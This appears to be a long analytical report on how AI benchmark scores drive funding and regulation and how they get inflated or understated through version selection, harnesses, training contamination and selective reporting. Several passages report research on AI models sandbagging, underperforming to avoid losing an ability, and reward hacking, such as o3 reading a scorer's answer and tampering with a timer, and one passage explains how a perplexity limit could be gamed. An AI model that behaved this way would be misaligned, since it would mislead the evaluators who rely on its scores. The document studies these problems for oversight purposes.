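For the third evaluation, the ministry also plans what one official called a "moving target". *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용* (서, 2026) reports that the ministry will decide the direction of development and the method of evaluation together with the companies, because the field changed so much during the second round. New tests are harder to prepare for. But if the teams help to choose them, each will presumably argue for the tests it expects to do well on.

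Some of the remaining developers want benchmarks to count for less. One told reporters that even a fairly small model can raise its score by concentrating on particular benchmarks. Several specialists were consulted for *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026). One of them, Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, suggested using a foreign index only as a pass mark or with a weight of 20% to 30%. He warned that giving it more influence would optimise the national budget for a foreign leaderboard. In August the index was worth 25 marks out of 100, which was already within the range he suggested. Lee also wanted usability measured by reproducible figures, such as response time and running cost, instead of a vote on impressions.

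In October Ryu announced a separate "frontier AI" programme, with about 4.7 trillion won of government investment and a similar amount from private investors. That is roughly 39 times the cost of the GPUs in the third round. 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, quotes him as saying that companies and experts agreed the country could not catch up by spreading resources across several teams. The programme aims for a model comparable to the best Chinese ones, because Ryu thought competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic.

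According to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026), the ministry planned to invite applications in December, as soon as parliament passed the budget, and to choose whom to invest in by about February. It had not settled the selection criteria by October. The two winners of the existing contest won't qualify automatically, though they may get some kind of preference. Because the government is buying a stake, the state-owned Korea Development Bank will also review the finances. Benchmark scores may matter less for the 4.7 trillion won than they did for the 40 billion.

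The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, also seems to have lost some faith in scores. In a post in late September, he wrote that the next goal should be AI that people in the field choose to use, not just a few more benchmark points, and he admitted that many still chose Chinese models (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전*). Counting how many companies adopt a model would be a measure closer to the outcome, as observed seat belt use is in road safety.

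### Prizes, computing time and purchasing elsewhere

Scores decided the money more directly in a US contest than in South Korea. DARPA, the defence department's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Teams built AI systems that had to find and repair security flaws in widely used software without human help. DARPA had planted many of the flaws without telling the teams where they were. Systems scored higher the more flaws they found and fixed, and the faster and more accurately they worked. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

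The test was held out, the task was close to what DARPA wanted done, and an attempted repair either worked or it didn't. There was no panel of users and no vote on future plans. A general-purpose model has no list of correct results to be checked against, which makes the Korean ministry's job much harder.

Funders elsewhere have mostly chosen developers before there was a model to test. The European Commission's Large AI Grand Challenge divided €1 million and 8 million hours of GPU time among four companies in 2024, after experts reviewed their proposals. In April 2025, India chose the start-up Sarvam AI, also from proposals, to build a national language model and gave it the use of 4,096 GPUs. Germany committed public money to its Soofi model before anyone could test it. In Britain, judges award the £1 million Manchester Prize for AI that benefits the public. An applicant's earlier scores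 can help persuade reviewers in any of these schemes, but they do not determine the award.

When a funder pays in advance, the developer has no test to game, but the funder gets no early warning if the model turns out badly.

Public purchasing may come to depend more on scores. South Korea's Public Procurement Service is developing an evaluation of AI products that covers performance, reliability, transparency and risk management, according to the OECD's *AI initiatives from Korea*. The entry does not mention a minimum score. The US budget office's 2025 guidance on buying AI encourages federal agencies to test products before choosing one, but sets no national minimum score. In both cases a score is one consideration among several, though a purchasing officer could make it a requirement by writing a minimum into a contract, as Mississippi did with its police grants.

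### Rules under which a high score is bad news

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classes the most capable general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk". Their developers have extra duties to test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Under the Act, regulators should judge this with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. In practice the first test is simpler, because the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission.

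The amount of computing is harder to game than a test score, because a developer cannot lower it by having the model answer questions badly. But it is a crude guide to what a model can do, and benchmark results still matter in two situations where a developer benefits from a low score. The Commission can place a smaller model in the class based on several criteria, including its benchmark results and number of users. A developer above the limit can also argue that its model is an exception, and poor results would help its case.

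AI companies have written similar rules for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for areas such as biological weapons and hacking. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, where a model could open up entirely new routes to such harm, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish and follow frameworks of this kind.

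The company's managers decide which of these levels applies, using a range of tests and sometimes outside evaluators rather than a single score. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic (2025) explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had not established whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but had applied the protections because it could no longer rule this out.

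Requiring a company to apply protections unless its tests show that a model is harmless puts the burden of proof in a sensible place. It also makes a low score more valuable, because the company saves money and can release the model sooner.

Kan and colleagues write that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5, and that two OpenAI models, GPT 5.6 and Astra, met similar delays. They do not link these decisions to any particular score. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but has no power to block a release, so its results can only inform decisions by companies or ministers.

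### A limit measured by how well a model predicts text

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

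Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester takes a passage, shows the model the beginning, and notes the probability the model gave to the word that actually comes next. She repeats this for each word. (Models really work with fragments of words, called tokens.) If the passage has N words and the model gave the i-th one a probability of pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

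A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity, and companies would have to stop and show their safeguards before going below it.

The measure has advantages for this purpose. It needs no answer key or human graders, and a tester can use text too recent to have been in the model's training data. It also tends to improve smoothly as developers build larger models, whereas benchmark scores can jump.

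Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic (2026) gives its own perplexity figures and offers to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The last of these is a prediction of effort substitution. Developers first train a model to predict text, which directly lowers its perplexity. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing a program and the training process strengthens whatever leads to success. The second stage can make a model much better at useful or dangerous work without making it better at predicting text. If a limit applied only to perplexity, a company near the limit would stop improving the first stage and spend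 its money on the second, so its models would keep getting more capable while their perplexity stayed the same.

Gaming it in the other sense is also simple. Suppose a company's model has a perplexity of 8 and the minimum allowed is 9. Before the test, the company changes the model's output so that 80% of the weight is on the real prediction and 20% is spread evenly over 100,000 possible words. The probability of each correct word falls from 1/8 to almost exactly 1/10, and the measured perplexity rises to 10, which is within the limit. The model still ranks the words in the same order, so anyone who takes its first choice each time gets the same answers as before.

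An inspector with full access to the model would notice the noise, but one who can only send text and read back probabilities might not. A company could also use subtler methods.

Defining a limit relative to people has a further problem. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even fairly small models of the time guessed the next word better than people did. Those models could not do most office work or threaten human control. Because AI had already exceeded human ability on this measure by 2022, the companies would have to agree on how far below the human level perplexity must fall before a model is dangerous, and the human figure gives them little help with that.

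### Who runs the test, and which score pays

| Case | Who tests | What the score decides | Which result pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's foundation model project | An outside company, a government agency, experts and users | Which teams keep their GPUs | High |
| DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | The funder | Prize money | High |
| EU, Indian and British awards | Reviewers or judges read applications | Nothing directly; earlier scores may inform the choice | High, but weakly |
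| South Korean and US public purchasing | The buyer or the seller, depending on the contract | Usually informs the choice | High |
| EU AI Act | The developer, with the Commission able to check | Helps decide whether extra duties apply, after the amount of computing | Low |
| Companies' safety frameworks | Mostly the developer | Informs which safeguards a model needs | Low |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Not settled | When a company must show its safeguards | High perplexity, meaning poor prediction |

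The South Korean government and DARPA did not leave the testing to developers in the programmes that rewarded high scores. But when a low score benefits the developer, the developer does most of the testing. This arrangement is riskier because scoring low takes much less skill than scoring high, just as a police officer can report fewer tickets simply by writing fewer.

A developer can get a low score without cheating by giving the model fewer attempts at each test. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a test system on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. It will break into about 20% of systems if it gets one attempt at each, and about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if it gets ten. A company selling a security product could truthfully publish the second figure, while a company hoping to stay under a threshold could truthfully report the first. A determined attacker can keep trying,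 so his success rate will be closer to 89%.

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is also possible. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) told leading models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while answering general questions about as well as before. The researchers also trained models to hide a particular ability unless the user typed a password. A company could therefore submit a model that scores poorly on the tests its regulator reads while still scoring well on the tests its customers read.

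Models have occasionally lowered their own scores without anyone asking them to. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic test and a document stating that developers would remove the models' arithmetic ability if they scored above 50%. Some models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got more questions wrong than they did without the document. The setting was artificial, but the result means that testers who use a threshold may have to worry about the model's behaviour as well as the company's.

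No AI company is known to have deliberately lowered a score to avoid a restriction, but this is only mildly reassuring because such a case would be hard to detect. Commercial pressure also discourages companies from understating a model's hacking ability. Customers pay for models that write good code, and finding and fixing a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as exploiting one. A company that advertises its model as the best programmer on the market will struggle to persuade a regulator that the model is bad at hacking. Understating a model's ability to help with biological weapons would be easier, because few paying customers would notice a low score.

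## How AI benchmark scores come to overstate ability

Most developers want high scores, and they have more ways to get them than a traffic officer has to raise her ticket count. A developer can train dozens of versions of a model, choose among hundreds of benchmarks, adjust the conditions of each test and publish only the results it likes, all without stating anything false.

Scores can also rise by accident, when test questions get into the training data unnoticed. A funder gets an equally disappointing model whether the score was inflated by accident, selective reporting or deceit, but the remedies differ. Penalties do little to prevent accidents, and a developer who reports selectively has often broken no rule.

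### The best of many entries

The Chatbot Arena leaderboard ranks AI models by public vote. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores that adjust for the strength of each model's opponents. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some companies had entered many unreleased versions of a model under code names, and that the public leaderboard later showed only the version the company chose to release. They counted 27 such versions from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. They found none from universities.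 Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that users saw Cohere's model less often than rival models.

Testing several versions before choosing one is normal engineering, but it rewards luck as well as quality. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions. Each score contains a random error because it depends on which users happened to vote. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a single version has a 16% chance of scoring more than σ above its true level. With ten versions, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.841¹⁰, or 82%.

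To find the expected size of the winner's error, consider each possible value x. The best error equals x if one of the ten versions has an error of x and the other nine fall below it. If φ(x) is the normal density and Φ(x) is the chance that one error falls below x, the expected best error is

σ × ∫ x × 10 × φ(x) × Φ(x)⁹ dx = 1.54σ.

The developer has improved nothing, and its published score is 1.54 standard deviations too high.

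Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this in March 2025. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, σ was about 11 points, which gives the following figures.

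| Equally good versions entered | Expected error of the best score | In Arena points, if σ is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 |

### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company that can pick its best score benefits from noise.

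LMArena also estimated the advantage, at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The arithmetic above gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, σ falls to about 6 points, and the best of 50 scores would be about 14 points too high.

The much larger numbers in the dispute came from a simulation. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. These figures are hard to reconcile, since more versions should give a larger gain. LMArena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, which they had not measured on the leaderboard.

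Real versions do vary in quality, and Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097. If the true levels of a developer's versions vary with standard deviation s, the best of ten should score 1.54 × √(s² + σ²) above the average version, and luck accounts for σ²/(s² + σ²) of that lead. With s at 20 points and σ at 11, the winner would score about 35 points above average, with 27 points from real differences and 8 from luck. LMArena can therefore fairly argue that its tests help developers find their best models. But the 27 points reflect a better ability to win votes from Arena users, which may or may not make the model more useful at work.

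The bias from luck also shrinks after a model's release, because people keep voting and selection does not affect the new votes. If a chosen score rests on 3,000 votes and another 3,000 arrive, the bias halves, but by then the company has already announced its launch-day score.

LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions of a model at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. A developer that tests exactly ten avoids this label, but picking the best of ten versions raises the score by luck about two-thirds as much as picking the best of 50.

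In its first reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison replied that this was the problem, because a company could enter dozens of models and leave the other scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues believe only some developers knew they could test many versions, but LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

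### Llama 4's two versions

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which ranked second on the leaderboard. The version Meta released to the public was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena later tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

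LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version, whose answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. The model fell from second place to fifth in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters.

The drop to 32nd makes the released model look worse than it was, because many models had nearly the same score. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release, which is respectable but not second in the world.

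It is less clear whether Meta meant to deceive. The announcement included the word "experimental", but few readers would have guessed that they could not download the high-scoring model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained on test questions. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account may be second-hand, because he had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving on bad terms.

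Nobody has shown that Meta invented a score. The votes were real but belonged to a different model, much as the Fort Worth officers allegedly wrote real tickets and credited them to the wrong shifts. Using the best version for each test is selection, which becomes deceit when the company knowingly lets people believe that all the scores came from one model.

### Which results developers publish

A developer with only one model can still choose which test results to publish. Suppose two companies have equally good models and run both on the same 20 benchmarks. Each model will win about ten by chance. If each company publishes only its wins, its results will show its model beating the other on every test.

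*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the benchmarks that 11 leading developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared for only one model. The most popular, a set of problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A buyer who wants to compare two models will therefore often find that their developers published scores on different tests.

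Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a test of programming, but developers presented it as one in only 54% of the announcements that used it. Elsewhere they called it a test of reasoning or of a model's ability to act as an agent, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had created.

Criticism of a benchmark did not seem to stop developers from citing it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the exam came after that report.

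These findings are consistent with cherry-picking but do not prove it, because Baack and colleagues could not see the scores that developers left out. Some tests are new or suit only one kind of model. The researchers also looked only at announcements, and developers often publish longer lists of results in technical documents. Readers could tell how selective developers are only if developers named their tests before running them.

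### One model, two setups

To take most tests, a model needs a harness, the software that passes it each task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without rules, so a model has to work out the aim by playing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in November 2026, but only with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, showing that the same model scored 70.3% on the standard harness. A public buyer with a pass mark of 80% would have accepted the model only with the adapted harness.

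An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, had shown an even wider gap in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. With OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 99.9%. Constantin (2026) attributes the higher score to OpenAI's harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

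OpenAI thinks the official ARC-AGI-3 setup made its models look worse than they were. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. One setting preserved the model's reasoning from earlier moves, and the other condensed its record of the game when that grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

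A model cannot win a game it lacks the ability to play, whatever harness it runs in, so Constantin's headline exaggerates. OpenAI's figure is the better guide for a customer who will use the same settings, but it is a poor basis for comparing companies unless the tester gives every model an equally well-adapted setup.

Setups can cause large errors even when nobody is trying to raise a score, and those errors often lower it.

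| Model and test | Lower score | Higher score | What the tester changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 99.9% | Used OpenAI's harness |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | 100% | Used a harness adapted for OpenAI's models |
| Soofi S on Minerva-500 (mathematics) | 9.8% | 79.4% | Stopped cutting off long answers |
| Nemotron 3 Nano on Minerva-500 | 5.6% | 64.0% | Stopped cutting off long answers |
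| Llama 4 Scout on the Artificial Analysis index | 36 | 43 | Accepted answers in another format |

Developers have much more reason to look for errors that lower their scores than for errors that raise them, so published scores will tend to be too high even if everyone is honest.

### Test questions in the training data

Besides copying benchmark questions from the internet, a developer may buy or generate practice questions without knowing that some are reworded test questions. Training on these can raise a model's score even if the model has never seen the original wording.

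A well-documented case of contamination came to light in July 2026, in the training data of Soofi S, a model that a group of German research institutes and companies built to work well in German and English. Germany's economy ministry granted the project €20 million for the period to the end of July 2026, according to its coordinator, the German AI association KI-Bundesverband (2025). The project's report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), also names the ministry as its funder. The ministry is not known to have tied the money to a benchmark score.

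The developers had prepared a dataset of reworded practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks. Benchmarks often come in two parts, one labelled "train" for practice and another for the test, so the developers' software selected the parts labelled "train". But GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, has only a test part, which the website that hosts it labels "train" by default. The software therefore reworded the test questions, translated them into German and added both versions to the training data.

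The developers had been tracking the model's scores during training and noticed nothing odd. Its score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, or 22 more correct answers out of 198. The rise was gradual, and over the same period the model gained 18.3 points on a programming test. Some of the GPQA gain was presumably real too, but nobody can tell how much from the score alone.

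Outsiders found the GPQA questions in the training data within days of the launch, because the project had published the data. The developers confirmed the mistake and withdrew the GPQA scores, along with a group of results they had labelled "held-out", because it included GPQA. One of the model's selling points at launch had been its GPQA score, which was 9.6 points higher than that of Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model with the same design, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026).

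The developers recalculated the averages for all 16 models in their comparison and said the rankings had not changed. Ellamind also tested Soofi S on questions it had kept private and confirmed the results. That is useful evidence, though Ellamind is a company in the consortium that made the model.

This looks like an accident, and it has a specific cause that outsiders could check. The developers now compare each dataset with a list of permitted training material instead of trusting its label. They also search the data for runs of words that match test questions, but this search alone could easily have missed the GPQA questions, because the software had reworded or translated them.

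Most leading companies do not publish their training data, so the same mistake at one of them could go unnoticed for years. Soofi's developers were embarrassed because they had been open, as Naver was in South Korea. A funder that punished every contamination case equally would also discourage openness.

### Practising for the test

The corrected dataset still contains reworded practice questions from other benchmarks, which the developers included on purpose and disclosed. Training on these questions probably teaches a model some of the subject and some tricks for passing the test, much as old exam papers do for a student. If the developers would otherwise have spent the effort on something more useful, adding the questions is effort substitution.

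Soofi's coding results show why a funder might worry. The model beat Nemotron on two well-known programming tests, by 1.6 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MBPP. On LBPP, a newer test designed with contamination in mind, it scored 31.0% against Nemotron's 38.1%. Practice on familiar kinds of question or other differences in the training data could produce this pattern, and one test is too little to decide between them.

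An experiment by Singh and colleagues gives clearer evidence. They trained several copies of a model on the same total amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of Arena-style requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result does not show how far a model would climb on the real leaderboard. But it does show that a developer can double one score while most other abilities change little.

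If Soofi's developers had wanted to raise its GPQA score dishonestly, they could have done deliberately what their software did by mistake. Many practices fall between that and honest training, which is why the dispute over Motif's training data in South Korea was so hard to settle.

### Models that exploit the scoring rule

A model can also inflate its own score without the developer's knowledge. During reinforcement learning, a program usually grades the model's attempts. If the program accepts a shortcut, training can teach the model to take shortcuts, which it may then also take on a benchmark.

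In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured how often models try to raise their scores without doing the task as intended. One task asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a piece of code run faster. Instead, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already worked out, returned it, and interfered with the timer. METR found such behaviour in about 30% of o3's attempts at one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1% at a larger set of software tasks. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that the model could see the full scoring program in the research tasks.

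*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tests for such behaviour. The researchers took programming tasks and changed the automatic checks so that they contradicted the written instructions. No honest solution could pass, so every pass meant the model had ignored the instructions or tampered with the checks. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these tasks. When the researchers hid the checks from the models, the pass rate fell to nearly zero. The 76% is not an estimate of cheating on ordinary tests, where a model can often pass by doing the work.

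Exploiting the scoring rule inflates scores most on the hardest benchmarks, which attract the most attention. If a model can solve a share p of the tasks and exploits the scoring rule on a share c of the rest, its score is p + (1 − p)c. With c at 10%, a model that can solve 60% of the tasks scores 64%, a minor error. A model that can solve only 20% scores 28%, which overstates its ability by 40%.

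In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its own models had gone looking for a benchmark's answer key.

These cases are the closest that AI testing comes to New Zealand's false breath tests. The device recorded a test whether or not a driver was there, just as a scoring program records a pass whether or not the model did the work. The police officer knew the entry was false, but a developer may publish an inflated score in good faith. A developer that reads the model's working, finds the shortcut and publishes the score anyway is being deceitful.

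No leading developer is known to have announced a score from a test it never ran, which fits the prediction that invented scores will be rare when outsiders can repeat the test. A company could probably get a similar score at less risk by carefully choosing which results to report.

### Equal scores, unequal work

A score can overstate a model's usefulness even if nobody has gamed it. The research group Epoch AI collects benchmark results and also tries out models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons why a model's benchmark results can differ from its performance on real work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to mark, and they often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, not by what people can do. Developers also train models for the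 tests, which is the only one of these reasons that involves gaming.

Epoch published a larger comparison of newer models in November 2026. Its staff marked six models by hand against the standard they expect of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met it on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly level at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but on the work tasks Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They did better on narrower work, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

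A month earlier, the index had been a better guide. The previous versions, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were two points apart on it, and both averaged 65% on Epoch's work. Even then, the similar totals hid different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* points out that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering. A funder that needs software would care about only part of the index.

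The 17-point gap is also specific to Epoch. Its tasks come from one small organisation, and its own staff did the marking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, though they thought it weak at software engineering. Neither test establishes which model is more useful in general, and their disagreement suggests that the answer depends on the type of work.

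A near-tie on an index is weak evidence that two models are equally useful, because models with similar scores can differ widely even when the index is good. Suppose scores and usefulness are both normally distributed across models and have a correlation of ρ. Two models with the same score will then differ in usefulness, on average, by √(1 − ρ²) times as much as two models picked at random. With a correlation of 0.9, which would be excellent, they will differ 44% as much. Scores are much better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ranking the leaders, and a contest like South Korea's uses them mostly to rank the leaders.

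Over longer periods, higher scores have come with more useful work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported that the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting, and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model.

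Ordinary benchmark scores rose steeply over roughly the same period. On Epoch's index, Llama 4 Maverick's score of 132 ranked 15th in April 2025. By late 2026 it was tied for 160th, and the best score was 173. This rise cannot be due only to developers selecting results and training for tests, because their models also became 16 times as likely to complete a paid project to a professional standard.

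The Remote Labor Index is still a benchmark, and the 41.3% figure comes from the company that sells the model. The index measures something closer to the outcome than an exam score does, because a client could use the finished work. It would be harder to game than a multiple-choice test, but a funder that paid developers according to their scores would still give them a reason to practise on the kinds of freelance project it includes and neglect work that nobody can hand over as a finished file.

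## How outsiders check AI test scores

The 41.3% figure for Claude Fable 5.2 came from Anthropic, so a funder planning to rely on it would want someone else to confirm it. The most obvious way is to rerun the test, whereas Connecticut's auditors could not repeat a traffic stop.

### Running the same test again

Epoch AI checked published scores on GPQA Diamond, the 198 graduate-level science questions that Soofi's developers trained on by accident. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and compared the published score with its own result.

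| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
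| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. It also found no sign that developers had asked a model each question many times and submitted the most common answer, which would raise a score.

Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so its figure comes from another tester whose result it endorsed. Of the seven developers that reported their own scores, six reported higher scores than Epoch did. Across all seven, the developers' scores were an average of 1.1 points higher. If the differences were due to chance alone, at least six of the seven would be higher about one time in 16. Developers' scores may therefore be biased slightly upwards, but by too little to matter to most funders.

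The comparison could have missed larger errors in a single score. Because the standard errors were 2 to 3 points, a developer would have had to overstate its result by about 4 to 6 points before the difference became significant. The standard errors also seem too large for comparing the two scores. For a model that gets 73% of 198 questions right, √(0.73 × 0.27 / 198) is 3.2 points, which matches the figure for Opus 4.1. That formula treats the questions as a random draw from a larger pool, but Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so luck in the draw affected both scores equally.

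Even so, the result is good evidence that developers do not commonly misreport their scores on this benchmark. It has little bearing on the other kinds of inflation. Soofi's contaminated score would have passed the check, because a model that has memorised an answer will give it to any tester. Llama 4 Maverick did pass, because its disputed score was on a different leaderboard. The check also cannot detect a company publishing only its most flattering benchmarks, since those scores may all be accurate.

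### New questions of the same difficulty

A tester can check whether a model has memorised a test by writing new questions that are no harder and seeing whether the score falls. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) made this method well known among developers of language models. The researchers studied GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that had been online since 2021. People wrote about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. The researchers matched these to the originals on the number of solution steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them, and at first kept them private so that developers could not train on them.

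The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. The leading models' scores hardly changed. Models more likely to reproduce the text of the old problems tended to lose more points, which suggests they had partly memorised those problems.

Exams written by others are a cheaper source of new questions. In *MathArena*, Balunović and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics competitions soon after they took place. They found strong signs of contamination in scores on the 2024 AIME, an American competition, but the best models also did well on competitions too recent to have been in their training data. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the standard error for a model that solves 80% of them is about 7 percentage points. This makes one year's result a poor way to tell two good models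 apart.

Some testers write spare questions in advance. MINT Research, which summarises work on AI governance, reports that the industry group MLCommons keeps reserve prompts for its safety benchmark AILuminate so it can replace the ones in use.

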